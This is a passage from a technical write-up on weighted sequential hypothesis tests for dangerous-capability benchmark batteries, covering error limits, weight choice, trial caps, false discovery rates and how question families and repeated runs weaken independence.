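The constant C_W is the sum of the K − m largest weights multiplied by the sum of the reciprocals of the m smallest. If all the weights are equal, C_W is m(K − m), which gives the unweighted threshold. C_W can't be smaller than this, because every weight in the first sum is at least as large as every weight whose reciprocal is in the second. Bose and Bartroff call C_W the price of weighting, because unequal weights raise the required gap.

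Only the ratios between weights matter. Doubling all the weights doubles the first sum, halves the second, and leaves the gaps between benchmarks unchanged.

The four-benchmark battery from the previous section shows how the drawback of weighting compares with the head start it gives. After 20 trials the log-likelihood ratios were 4.05 for A, 2.09 for B, −2.81 for C and −3.79 for D, and the evaluator knew that two capabilities were present. If A and B are the signals, and one benchmark has a weight of 4 and the others 1, C_W is (4 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 10, compared with 4 for equal weights.

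| Benchmark with a weight of 4 | Gap required | Gap after 20 trials | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.38 | 4.90 | stop |
| A (present) | 5.30 | 4.90 | continue |
| B (present) | 5.30 | 6.29 | stop |
| C (absent) | 5.30 | 3.52 | continue |
| D (absent) | 5.30 | 4.50 | continue |

A weight saves trials only if it goes to a signal that would otherwise have delayed the decision. Weighting C or D is a wrong guess and, as expected, prolongs the test. Weighting A is a correct guess, but it also prolongs the test. A was already well ahead, so its head start doesn't change the gap between B and C, and the evaluator still has to meet the higher threshold.

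### Why the error limit survives the weights

The proof adapts the swap argument, or change of measure, used for the unweighted gap rule. Suppose an absent capability j finishes ahead of a present capability k by at least the required gap, c. Without the head starts, j's log-likelihood ratio is ahead of k's by at least c − log(Wⱼ/Wₖ). The chance of this mistake is therefore at most e⁻ᶜ × Wⱼ/Wₖ, compared with e⁻ᶜ without weights.

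Summing this bound over all pairs of an absent and a present capability gives e⁻ᶜ times the total weight of the absent capabilities times the total reciprocal weight of the present ones. The evaluator doesn't know which capabilities are present, so the threshold has to cover the worst case, in which the present capabilities are the m with the smallest weights. The product of the two totals is then C_W, and a gap of c = log(1/α) + log C_W makes the bound equal to α.

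The argument assumes that benchmarks are independent of each other, but not that the trials within a benchmark are. For the unweighted rules, He and Bartroff (2019), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential FDR and pFDR control with (or without) prior information*, likewise prove error control for independent streams and add the i.i.d. assumption only to prove optimality. If trials within a benchmark depend on one another, an evaluator still needs a log-likelihood ratio that accounts for the dependence, which a simple sum over passes and fails does not.

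### The weighted gap-intersection test

An evaluator who knows only that there are between ℓ and u signals can use the weighted gap-intersection test. It has the same three stopping conditions as the unweighted version, applied to the weighted log-likelihood ratios. The weights enter through the four thresholds:

| Threshold | Value |
|---|---|
| Upper limit | log(2/α) + log of the sum of the K − ℓ largest weights |
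| Lower limit (with a minus sign) | log(2/β) + log of the sum of the reciprocals of the u smallest weights |
| Gap for stopping with exactly ℓ signals | log(2/α) + log C_W, calculated with m = ℓ |
| Gap for stopping with exactly u signals | log(2/β) + log C_W, calculated with m = u |

Each row contains a 2 because a mistake can happen in two ways. For example, a false alarm occurs if an absent capability crosses the upper limit or if it finishes ahead of a present one by the required gap. Bose and Bartroff give half of α to each way. With no useful bounds on the number of signals, the test becomes a weighted intersection rule, and the evaluator can replace the 2 with a 1 because a mistake can then happen in only one way. That lowers each limit by 0.69 and saves about seven trials per benchmark at the usual floor and concern rates.

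The published proof of these thresholds leaves out one case. Song and Fellouris allow for a gap mistake whatever the true number of signals. Bose and Bartroff allow for a false alarm of this kind only when there are exactly ℓ signals, and for a miss only when there are exactly u. But the test can also stop by chance under the ℓ condition when there are more than ℓ signals. With ten equally weighted benchmarks, five signals, bounds of 1 and 10, and errors of 5%, counting every pair of an absent and a present capability at the published threshold gives a bound of 6.9% for gap mistakes alone, which exceeds the full 5% allowance.

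The real risk is much smaller because, when there are more than ℓ signals, this mistake also requires at least two present capabilities to be at or below the lower limit at the same moment. Adding that requirement to the change of measure brings the bound in this example below 0.04%. An evaluator who doesn't want to rely on this extra step can calculate C_W for every number of signals from ℓ to u and use the largest value in both gap thresholds. In the example, this raises the gap for the ℓ condition by about 1.

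### What one weight does to both errors

Holm's weights divide only the allowance for false alarms, and a benchmark with a larger weight gets a larger share. A sequential test also has an allowance for missed capabilities, and the same weights divide it so that a larger weight gives a smaller share.

Under the weighted intersection rule, benchmark j needs an ordinary log-likelihood ratio of log(1/α) + log(sum of all weights) − log Wⱼ to cross the upper limit. If the capability is absent, the argument behind Wald's test shows that the ratio reaches that level with a probability of at most α × Wⱼ/(sum of all weights). The benchmark's share of the false-alarm allowance is therefore proportional to its weight. A larger weight also means that the ratio must fall further to cross the lower limit, so the same calculation gives the benchmark a share of β proportional to 1/Wⱼ.

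Here are the figures for four benchmarks with errors of 5%, where one benchmark has a weight of 4 and the other three each have a weight of 1. The limits apply to the ordinary log-likelihood ratio.

| | False-alarm allowance | Miss allowance | Upper limit | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heavy benchmark | 2.86% | 0.38% | 3.56 | −5.56 |
| Each light benchmark | 0.71% | 1.54% | 4.94 | −4.17 |
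| Each benchmark, with equal weights | 1.25% | 1.25% | 4.38 | −4.38 |

Dividing each limit by the information per trial gives a rough estimate of how many trials each benchmark needs to reach it. The heavily weighted benchmark detects a capability sooner, in about 34 trials compared with 42 under equal weights, but takes longer to rule one out, about 61 trials compared with 48.

That suits an evaluator who is especially worried about one capability and would rather restrict a harmless model than release a dangerous one. But more than half of the battery's false-alarm allowance now goes to a single benchmark, so the lightly weighted benchmarks need about five more trials to raise an alarm. Their miss allowance is also slightly larger than before.

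A single weight also can't speed up the alarm without slowing down the clearance, because it moves both limits by the same distance in the same direction. To set the two separately, an evaluator can choose each benchmark's share of the false-alarm allowance and its share of the miss allowance. The Bonferroni bound covers any such split, provided each set of shares adds up to its allowance.

When all the benchmarks stop together, the weights can lengthen testing much more than they shorten it. If the heavy capability is present and the other three are absent, testing continues until the light benchmarks reach their lower limit, after about 46 trials instead of 48. If all four capabilities are absent, testing continues until the heavy benchmark reaches its limit, and the length rises from 48 trials per benchmark to 61. These figures ignore chance variation, which lengthens testing in every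 case. Stopping each benchmark separately would confine the delay to the heavy one.

### What the optimality theorems promise

Bose and Bartroff proved that both weighted tests are asymptotically optimal for any fixed set of weights. The theoretical minimum is the one Song and Fellouris derived for unweighted tests, so the leading terms are the same.

The proof for the weighted gap test relies on the test having stopped by the first moment when every present capability leads every absent one by the full threshold. There are m(K − m) pairs of one present and one absent capability, and the lead in each pair grows at a steady average rate. The weights change the required lead only by a fixed amount. As α shrinks, this amount becomes negligible relative to log(1/α), which grows without limit.

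The theorem holds for bad weights as well as good ones. An evaluator could give the largest weights to the least likely capabilities and the test would still be asymptotically optimal. Weights therefore do no harm in the limit, but good weights bring no benefit there either, so the case for using them has to come from tests with ordinary error rates.

Another theorem covers the case where the number of benchmarks, K, grows as α shrinks. The weighted gap test stays optimal if K grows more slowly than the fourth root of |log α| and log C_W grows more slowly than |log α|. If all the weights stay between two fixed positive numbers, the condition on K is enough. He and Bartroff had already found the fourth-root condition for the unweighted rules. It comes from a bound on the extra time the evaluator spends waiting for the slowest pair. This bound grows in proportion to the number of pairs, which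 can be as high as K²/4, times the square root of |log α|. For the bound to become negligible next to |log α|, K² must grow more slowly than the square root of |log α|, so K must grow more slowly than the fourth root.

At a 5% error rate, the fourth root of |log α| is 1.3. It reaches 10 only when α is about 1 in 10^4343. The condition is about rates of growth, so it doesn't set a maximum number of benchmarks for any given α. It also comes from a cautious bound that a better proof might improve. Still, a battery of ten benchmarks at 5% is far from the situation the theorem describes.

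#### Weights that come from data

Weights may come from data, such as an older model's results. Bose and Bartroff model them as random draws from a known distribution. The evaluator draws the weights before the first trial and calculates the thresholds from them, so the error limit holds for every possible draw.

The expected stopping time, averaged over the draws, is asymptotically optimal under the fourth-root condition and two others. The expected logarithm of the largest weight must grow more slowly than |log α|, which prevents an absent capability from getting too large a head start. The expected logarithm of the reciprocal of the smallest weight must also grow more slowly than |log α|, which prevents a present capability from starting too far behind. Weights that take only two values meet both conditions, as do weights from the log-normal and Pareto distributions, which have long upper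 tails.

The evaluator can't use the same trials to set the weights and to run the test. Someone who runs ten trials, gives a large weight to the benchmark that is ahead, and then includes those ten trials in the log-likelihood ratio has used the same evidence twice, and the proof does not cover that case.

#### Limiting the proportion of false alarms instead

Some evaluators may accept a few false alarms if most of their alarms are right. They can limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of absent capabilities among those declared present. He and Bartroff proved that the gap and gap-intersection rules are also asymptotically optimal for this error rate, and Bose and Bartroff note that the same method extends to the weighted tests.

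The false discovery rate can't exceed the family-wise error rate, because the proportion of alarms that are false is zero when there are no false alarms and at most one otherwise. It also can't be less than 1/K of the family-wise error rate, because a single false alarm makes up at least 1/K of the alarms. The two rates therefore differ by at most a factor of K, which changes the evidence required by at most log K. As α shrinks, log K becomes negligible next to |log α|, so controlling the false discovery rate instead saves nothing to first order. But with ten benchmarks and a 5% error rate, log K is 2.3 and |log α| is 3.0, so the saving could be substantial.

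### Good and bad weights in simulation

Bose and Bartroff tested the weighted gap test on simulated batteries of 200 to 400 streams. Each trial produced a normally distributed score with a standard deviation of 1. Ten percent of the streams had a signal, which raised the mean score from 0 to 0.15. The permitted error rates were 5%. They ran each setting 10,000 times.

In each run, the simulation first guessed which streams had signals. A stream with a positive guess got five times the weight of a stream without one. The quality of the guesses varied, but on average 10% of the streams got the larger weight in every weighted scenario. With 200 streams, the expected numbers were:

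| Scenario | Signals with the larger weight (of 20) | Other streams with the larger weight (of 180) | Average stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 13.8 | 6.2 | shorter than unweighted |
| Noisy | 2.0 | 18.0 | longer than unweighted |
| Misleading | 0.1 | 19.9 | longest |

The order was the same for every number of streams. Noisy weights made the tests take longer, even though they favoured signals and other streams equally, because unequal weights raise C_W whether or not they are informative.

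Genovese and colleagues had used the same model of guesses and weights in 2006 for tests with a fixed number of trials, where bad weights cause missed signals instead of longer tests. They found that they detected substantially more signals with good weights and lost few with poor ones, even when no true signal received the larger weight. A strong signal usually has such a small p-value that it passes even with a reduced weight. They attach the condition that the weights must not be too large.

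#### How much of the stopping time the theory explains

The simulation's settings allow a comparison of the theory with a test of realistic accuracy. In the simulation, |log α| is 3.0. With 200 streams, 20 of them signals, the unweighted C_W is 20 × 180 = 3,600, and its logarithm is 8.2. The theorem treats log C_W as negligible relative to |log α|, but here it is nearly three times as large.

The lead of a signal over a stream without one grows by an average of 0.0225 per round, so the leading term comes to 133 trials per stream, and log C_W adds another 364. The total of 497 is still far too low, because the test cannot stop until the weakest-looking of the 20 signals is clearly ahead of the strongest-looking of the other 180 streams. A rough calculation, using the typical extremes of 20 and 180 normally distributed values, puts the average length at 1,700 to 1,800 trials per stream. The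 leading term is less than a tenth of this, and by the same calculation it would make up half of the total only at an error rate of about 1 in 10^25.

The proof of optimality also does not explain why informative weights helped. Giving 20 of the 200 streams five times the weight of the others raises C_W from 3,600 to 5,200, which adds about 16 trials. In a typical informative run, six signals do not get the extra weight and six other streams get it by mistake. The bound in the proof depends on the worst pair, in which the stream without a signal starts log 5 ahead of the signal, so it implies that informative weights should make the test longer.

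Informative weights made the test shorter because its length depends on the slowest signal, and about two thirds of the signals that could be slowest have a head start. This effect depends on the whole group of signals, so a bound on the worst pair cannot capture it. The rough calculation does, and it reproduces the order found in the simulation. It also suggests that the differences are small, with about 3% fewer trials for informative weights and about 2% more for noisy or misleading ones.

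This simulation tested only the weighted gap test, so the results apply to an evaluator who knows the exact number of signals. It also used far more hypotheses than a capability battery contains. The paper's examples come from fields where such numbers are normal or where earlier studies supply natural weights, and none comes from AI testing. In genomics, researchers can favour genes with known links to a disease. In a drug trial with several treatments, they can favour those that did well in earlier phases, and in brain imaging, regions that pilot data point to.

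With ten benchmarks and two signals, log C_W is 2.8 for equal weights, about the same as |log α| at 5%. If one of the ten has a weight of 5, log C_W rises to 3.2, and the required gap grows by 0.4. The weighted benchmark gets a head start of 1.6, so the weight is a net gain if it falls on the signal that would otherwise finish last.

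## A worked design for five capability benchmarks

This constructed example does not require the evaluator to know how many capabilities are present. The names of its five benchmarks are only labels. Each benchmark has a floor rate of 0.2 and a concern rate of 0.4. The evaluator accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm but only a 1% chance of any missed capability, because a miss would do more harm. The weights are 2 for biology, 1 each for cyberattack and AI research, and 0.5 each for manipulation and deception.

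### Limits and expected lengths

If the number of signals could be anything from zero to five, only the intersection rule applies. Bose and Bartroff still halve the error rates here, but the evaluator can use the full 5% and 1%, because without a gap condition each kind of error can happen in only one way. Song and Fellouris don't halve the rates either in the unweighted limits they take from De and Baron.

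The weights add up to 5 and their reciprocals to 6.5. The upper base limit is therefore log(5/0.05) = 4.61, and the lower is −log(6.5/0.01) = −6.48. Subtracting the logarithm of the weight from each gives the limits for the ordinary log-likelihood ratio, which for biology are 3.91 and −7.17. Dividing these limits by the information per trial gives the approximate average lengths in the table.

| Benchmark | Weight | Share of false alarms | Share of misses | Trials to alarm | Trials to clear |
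|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2 | 2% | 0.08% | 37 | 78 |
| Cyberattack, AI research | 1 | 1% each | 0.15% each | 44 | 71 |
| Manipulation, deception | 0.5 | 0.5% each | 0.31% each | 51 | 63 |
| Any benchmark, with equal weights | 1 | 1% | 0.2% | 44 | 68 |

A fixed-size test with a Bonferroni correction needs about 137 trials on each benchmark. Nineteen passes out of 50 are enough for an alarm on biology, and 21 are needed on manipulation.

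The weights affect the order of the verdicts much more than the total number of trials. If every capability is absent and each benchmark stops separately, the battery takes about 346 trials with these weights and 340 with equal ones. If only the biology capability is present, the totals are 305 and 316, respectively. Compared with equal weights, these weights let the biology benchmark raise an alarm seven trials sooner when the capability is present, but the benchmark takes ten more trials when it is absent.

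### Why a joint stop takes longer than the slowest average

If all five benchmarks have to stop together, the average length is well above 78 trials, the longest average in the table, because each battery has to wait for whichever benchmark is slowest. Run lengths vary widely: when a capability is absent, the number of trials needed to clear it has a standard deviation of 34 to 38. If two benchmarks each need 71 trials on average, the later one finishes after about 91 trials on average.

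If all five capabilities are absent, the last benchmark takes about 115 trials on average to reach its limit, by a rough calculation. The intersection rule can take longer, up to about 130 trials, because a benchmark that crossed its limit early may have moved back across it by the time the last one reaches its own.

A joint stop would therefore use between 580 and 660 trials in total, compared with 685 for the fixed-size design and 346 for separate stops. The Bonferroni bound also covers separate stops, so the evaluator can keep the same limits and stop each benchmark as soon as it crosses one. The rest of the example assumes separate stops.

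### Setting the weights

The evaluator has to decide whether the weights should reflect how likely a capability is, how dangerous it would be, or how useful an early verdict on it would be. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, give an example of the last kind when they test rules for releasing AI-written answers without human review. Each rule combines a minimum score from an automatic checker with a limit on the number of attempts. They use Holm's weighted procedure and reserve a third of the total weight for the rules that allow the most attempts, because those rules automate the most work if they prove safe. They fix all the weights before collecting any pilot data.

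A capability evaluator can show the same discipline with a written protocol dated before the first trial. A developer that wrote the protocol could give a very low weight to a benchmark it wanted to clear quickly. If four benchmarks have a weight of 1 and the fifth has a weight of 0.01, the fifth takes about 51 trials to clear instead of 68, and about 86 to raise an alarm instead of 44. Its share of the miss allowance rises from 0.2% to 0.96%, so almost all of the permitted risk falls on the benchmark the developer most wants to pass. The limit for the battery is still 1%, and the other four benchmarks become slower to clear, at about 101 trials each. Manipulating the weights can therefore do only limited damage, but it is still a good reason to let someone who doesn't gain from an early release choose them.

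### When an older model suggests a lower bound

If an older model had one of the five capabilities, the evaluator may be willing to assume that its successor has at least one. The gap-intersection test can use this bound, but in this design the leading term is 50 trials per benchmark with or without it. Because the limit on misses is strict, clearing the absent capabilities takes longest, and the evaluator still has to clear them.

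The bound also activates one of the gap conditions, so the evaluator has to halve the false-alarm allowance after all. The base upper limit rises from 4.61 to 5.19, and every alarm takes about six more trials. If the assumption is wrong, perhaps because the developer trained the new model to refuse such tasks, the evaluator will declare a capability present in a model that shows none. The older model's results are more useful for setting weights, because a wrong guess there lengthens testing without breaking the error limits.

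### Choosing the two rates

The floor and concern rates affect the number of trials needed much more than the weights do. If the concern rate is 0.3 instead of 0.4, the biology benchmark takes about 139 trials to raise an alarm and 279 to clear.

Raising the concern rate to 0.5 would save money, because the biology benchmark would clear a model after about 37 trials instead of 78. But the 1% limit on misses would then apply only to models that succeed at least half the time. A model with a true success rate of 0.4 would have about a 5% chance of being cleared on biology, compared with at most 0.08% in the original design. The reported error limits would be the same for both designs, so a report on such a test should state p0 and p1 next to α and β.

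The five benchmarks can have different rates. This changes how much each pass or fail adds to the total, but the limits in the example stay the same.

#### True rates outside the two values

As with a single Wald test, the error limits also hold for every success rate below 0.2 or above 0.4. To see why, suppose each trial is decided by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, and counts as a pass if the number is below the model's success rate. With the same random numbers, lowering the rate from 0.2 to 0.1 turns some passes into fails and no fails into passes, so the log-likelihood ratio is never higher than it would have been at 0.2. Any run that reaches the upper limit at 0.1 would therefore also have reached it at 0.2, so a false alarm can't be more likely at the lower rate. By the same reasoning, raising the rate above 0.4 can't make a miss more likely.

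The test also gets shorter. On the biology benchmark, it clears a model with a true rate of 0.1 after about 38 trials and raises an alarm for a model with a true rate of 0.6 after about 13.

An evaluator can therefore find less cautious limits by simulating only the two chosen rates, where errors are most likely. Xing uses the same shortcut for normally distributed data in *Sequential Multiple Testing of Multiple Composite Hypotheses*.

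#### True rates between the two values

Statisticians call the range between p0 and p1, where neither verdict counts as a mistake, the indifference zone. The sequential test is least efficient there. At a true rate of 0.293, where the evidence favors neither verdict on average, the test takes an average of 141 to 154 trials, depending on the weight, which is longer than the fixed-size test. Because the weights differ, the test returns "present" almost two times in three for biology and about half the time for manipulation, although the model is equally good at both. If an evaluator would be uncomfortable with that difference, the zone is too wide or the weights are too far apart.

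Xing offers two improvements. The first is a test that estimates the success rate as results arrive and is asymptotically optimal for true rates both inside and outside the indifference zone. Early estimates are noisy, so Xing recommends a small pilot stage, with ten observations in the paper's example. The second is to allow more than two hypotheses per benchmark. A company with separate thresholds for "High" and "Critical" could then test for three levels of ability at once, with an indifference zone between neighbouring levels.

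### A cap on trials and the verdict "undecided"

Each benchmark needs a cap on trials because testing a borderline model can take many trials to reach a verdict, and the size of the question pool limits the number of trials anyway. With a cap of 200 trials per benchmark, about 1% of runs or fewer reach the cap without a verdict when the true rate is at the floor or the concern rate. When the true rate is 0.293, about a quarter of runs do, and raising the cap to 300 reduces that share to a little over a tenth.

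The cap doesn't weaken either error limit as long as the evaluator reports these benchmarks as undecided. A capped test gives a verdict only when the uncapped test would have given the same one at the same moment. The limits can fail if the evaluator then treats "undecided" as one of the two verdicts:

- If undecided benchmarks count as present, the limit on misses still holds. The chance of at least one false alarm can rise from 5% to about 9% when all five true rates are at the floor. A cap of 300 reduces the increase to about 0.2 percentage points.
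- If they count as absent, the limit on false alarms still holds, but the chance of a miss can be more than twice the permitted 1%.

The first policy is better for a battery designed to avoid misses. The evaluator should choose it before testing starts and set the cap high enough that the extra false alarms are rare. A third option is to send the undecided benchmarks to human experts, who can examine what the model did instead of only counting passes.

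### Which claim needs which correction

The design above splits both error allowances among the benchmarks because the evaluator wants a separate verdict on each. A company that only wants to show that its model has none of the five capabilities doesn't have to split the allowance for misses.

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, explains why with the example of upholstery fabric. A buyer accepts the fabric only if it meets nine standards, for properties such as strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and flammability. The null hypothesis is that the fabric fails at least one standard. Berger tests each property at the full error level α and accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine tests. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

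If the fabric is unacceptable, it fails at least one standard. To be accepted, it would have to pass the test for that standard, which happens with probability at most α, and having to pass the other eight tests as well can only make acceptance less likely. This proof doesn't assume that the tests are independent. Berger points out that some of the nine measurements are probably correlated and that a realistic joint model of them would be very difficult to build, but the proof doesn't require one. It also doesn't depend on the rule for stopping each test, so it works for sequential tests.

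In the five-benchmark battery, the evaluator can therefore allow a 1% chance of a miss on each benchmark. The lower limit becomes log(1/0.01) = 4.61 for all five, and a harmless model needs about 50 trials to clear each one, or about 252 in total instead of 346. The evaluator can also stop the whole battery at the first alarm, because the claim has already failed.

The shorter test supports only the combined claim. If a model has all five capabilities, the chance that the evaluator declares all five absent is at most 1%, but the chance of declaring at least one absent can be as high as 5%. If the shorter test raises an alarm for one capability and clears the other four, the results do not justify removing the safeguards for those four.

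The figures below are for equal weights.

| Claim | Mistake to limit | Correction | Trials to reach the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every capability is absent | saying so when at least one is present | none: 1% on each benchmark | 50 |
| At least one capability is present | saying so when none is | split the 5% five ways | 44 |
| These are present and those are absent | any wrong verdict | split both the 5% and the 1% | 44 for "present", 68 for "absent" |

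Under the first test, a developer's harmless model must pass all five benchmarks to be cleared, so it has five chances to fail by bad luck. Berger calls this the producer's risk, as opposed to the consumer's risk of accepting a bad product. To keep the producer's risk at 5%, the evaluator still has to split the allowance for false alarms among the five benchmarks.

The 1% limit is also not overcautious. Berger proved that, under mild conditions, the overall error can get arbitrarily close to the full level when one property just fails its standard and all the others are excellent. The equivalent here is an AI model that is dangerous in one area and very weak in the others. If several capabilities are present, the chance of declaring all of them absent is usually much lower.

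### Family-wise error or false discovery rate

Evaluators who want separate verdicts could limit the false discovery rate instead of the family-wise error rate. The argument for this is that family-wise control gets stricter with every added benchmark, which discourages thorough testing, while a few false alarms among many correct ones may do little harm. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, lists overly conservative family-wise corrections among the mistakes that researchers make with small evaluations. One example is a Bonferroni correction for comparisons that are strongly dependent because they share test items. But Arawjo doesn't recommend giving up family-wise control, and the paper's software applies a family-wise correction whenever it compares several pairs of systems.

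Controlling family-wise error is practical with five benchmarks. Splitting the 5% and 1% error allowances equally among them adds about 15 trials to reach an alarm and 18 to reach a clearance, compared with testing every benchmark at the full allowances.

Switching to the false discovery rate would also save less than it seems to. He and Bartroff's proof of false discovery rate control uses the same limits as family-wise error control, so an evaluator who relies on it saves no trials. To benefit from the weaker requirement, the evaluator has to find lower limits by simulation. He and Bartroff did this for ten data streams with a known number of signals, which let them calculate the error rates in advance. When the number is unknown, the limits have to work for every possible number, including zero. False alarms do the most harm when a model has none of the capabilities. In that case every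 alarm is false and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise rate, so the weaker requirement allows no higher chance of a false alarm.

Controlling the false discovery rate allows more false alarms when some capabilities are present. If two are present and the evaluator detects both, one false alarm is a third of all alarms, so a 5% false discovery rate permits a false alarm in about 15% of batteries. That may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to further tests by experts. It is harder to accept if each alarm leads to its own restrictions on users, because the third restriction is still mistaken even though the other two are correct.

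The objection is much stronger for missed capabilities. The counterpart of the false discovery rate is the false non-discovery rate, the expected proportion of present capabilities among those declared absent. If a model has one dangerous capability out of five and the evaluator misses it, only one of the five "absent" verdicts is wrong. A 1% limit on the false non-discovery rate would therefore allow a 5% chance of missing that capability. Adding benchmarks on which the model is harmless would raise the allowed chance, to 20% with 20 benchmarks in total.

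Cho and Sun chose family-wise control for a related reason. Their procedure approves a set of release rules, then uses the same pilot data to pick the one that automates the most work. The company could end up adopting any wrongly approved rule, so a low proportion of wrong approvals would not protect it.

Xing's error measure is a compromise for larger batteries. The evaluator sets a separate limit on the probability of each number of wrong verdicts, for example 5% for one or more and 0.1% for two or more. This allows an isolated mistake more readily than a cluster. Harmless benchmarks can't make a miss count for less, because the limits apply to the number of mistakes, not their proportion. But the measure counts false alarms and misses together, so an evaluator who considers a miss five times as unacceptable as a false alarm, as in this design, still needs a separate limit for misses.

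## Question families and repeated attempts: where independence fails inside a benchmark

The error limits in the five-benchmark design hold only if the trials are independent. In many benchmarks, several questions share a passage or come from one template, and evaluators often run each question several times. How much this weakens those limits depends on how the evaluator picks the questions and what the verdict is meant to cover.

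### What a random draw secures

If the evaluator draws each question at random from a large bank and asks it once, outcomes are i.i.d. even when the questions vary in difficulty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example with two tasks. An agent has a 20% success rate on one task and 80% on the other, and the easier task comes up in a quarter of draws. Every draw then has a 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35% chance of a pass.

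The difference in difficulty does not increase the variance of one pass/fail outcome, which is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, the same as for an agent that passes every task 35% of the time. The agent's inconsistency on each task contributes 0.16 of this total, and the difference between the tasks contributes the other 0.0675.

Two attempts at the same task are not independent. A pass on the first makes it more likely that the task is an easy one, which raises the chance of a pass on the second from 35% to 54%. Questions about a shared passage can be dependent in the same way, because a model that has misread the passage may get all of them wrong.

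Families of related questions are harmless if the evaluator rarely draws two questions from the same family. In a bank of 5,000 questions in families of five, a random draw of 70 questions contains about two same-family pairs on average, while a draw of 14 complete families, also 70 questions, contains 140. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites the general result from econometrics that the need to treat data as clustered depends on how researchers drew the sample, and not only on whether related units give similar results.

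Asking questions in order of difficulty also violates the independence assumption. Suppose a model can solve the 20 easiest questions in a benchmark of 100 and none of the others, which puts it exactly at the floor rate. If the evaluator starts with the easiest questions, the model passes the first seven, which always triggers an alarm in a test meant to limit false alarms to 1%. If the evaluator starts with the hardest, 22 failures in a row are enough to clear even a model that can solve 40 of the 100. Shuffling the questions solves this with no downside.

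### When the bank is small

With a small bank, the evaluator has to decide whether the verdict is about those particular questions or about a wider ability. Miller (2024) takes the wider view in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which started much of the recent discussion, and treats the questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions, so that the score measures an underlying skill. On this view, a shuffled bank still gives i.i.d. outcomes if the evaluator asks each question once, and the only difficulty is that the questions may run out. The view is weak where it assumes that benchmark authors chose their questions at random. Milletarì and Kundu call this a modelling assumption and add that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

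If the verdict is about the model's score on this particular bank, each question used changes the chance of passing the next one. Suppose a model can solve 20 of 100 questions, drawn at random, and passes 10 of the first 20. It can solve only 10 of the remaining 80, so its chance of passing the next question is 12.5%. The outcomes are dependent, but in a way that pulls the running score back towards the bank's average.

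Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, developed bounds for questions drawn from a finite bank that stay valid however often the evaluator checks them. These bounds are tighter than those for an unlimited bank. The difference is negligible when the sample is no larger than about the square root of the bank's size, and substantial when the sample is a sizeable fraction of the bank. For a test of 70 trials, the bounds would be barely tighter with a bank of 5,000 questions but substantially tighter with a bank of 200.

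Wald's test can use the same information. If the two hypotheses are that the model can solve 20 or 40 of the 100 questions, the first pass adds log(40/20), or 0.69, as usual. After ten passes, the next one adds log(30/10), or 1.10, because 30 solvable questions would remain if there had been 40, but only 10 if there had been 20. A 21st pass rules out "absent", the hypothesis that the model can solve only 20.

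### The design effect

The survey statistician Leslie Kish used the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to measure how much grouping increases the variance of a sample's mean. Here m is the number of questions in each family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same family. If ρ is 0, a pass on one question doesn't change the chance of a pass on another, and if ρ is 1, the model passes or fails the whole family together. For values between 0 and 1, a pass on one question raises the chance of a pass on another in the family from p to p + ρ(1 − p).

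For families of five questions with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. A benchmark of 200 such questions provides about as much information as 67 unrelated ones. At the floor rate of 20%, passing one question raises the chance of passing the next one in the family to 60%.

Miller measured the effect on the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true average, by comparing two formulas on results from Anthropic models. The usual formula assumes independent questions. The clustered formula adds a term for every pair of questions in the same family, and that term is positive if both scores are above average or both are below. The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect, so the design effects in this table are the squares of Miller's ratios of clustered to usual standard error.

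| Benchmark | Questions | Families | Clustered error ÷ naive error | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |

DROP and RACE-H both have several questions about each passage, but the implied correlation between questions on the same passage is roughly 0.5 for DROP and 0.1 for RACE-H. An evaluator therefore can't infer this correlation from a benchmark's layout and has to measure it.

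It can also be unclear what counts as a family. *2d-fet-bench* (2026), a benchmark of 128 transistor-design tasks, has 104 groups if tasks are grouped by shared specification, 82 if they are grouped by shared source image, and 61 if either link is enough. The largest of the 61 groups contains 31 tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalyses data on 228 tasks in 79 families from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The analysis weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between counting the family once and counting it nine times. Evaluators planning a sequential test should settle such choices before the first trial, because they affect when the test stops.

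### How little a repeated attempt adds

Repeated attempts at one question also form a family, and their results are often highly correlated. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two different prompts. The correlation between runs of the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

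At the median correlation of 0.744, five runs have a design effect of 4.0, making them equivalent to about 1.3 attempts at different problems. Even unlimited runs would add little, because the equivalent number of independent trials cannot exceed 1/ρ. The same limit applies when an AI model grades answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of the same answer by one model were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

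Zhou and colleagues used a low sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more consistent, so correlations may be lower at higher temperatures. Correlations also vary between models. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, mostly ran AI agents 64 times per question. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require tools and several steps, the correlation was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5, so an evaluator can't safely reuse the correlation measured on an older model.

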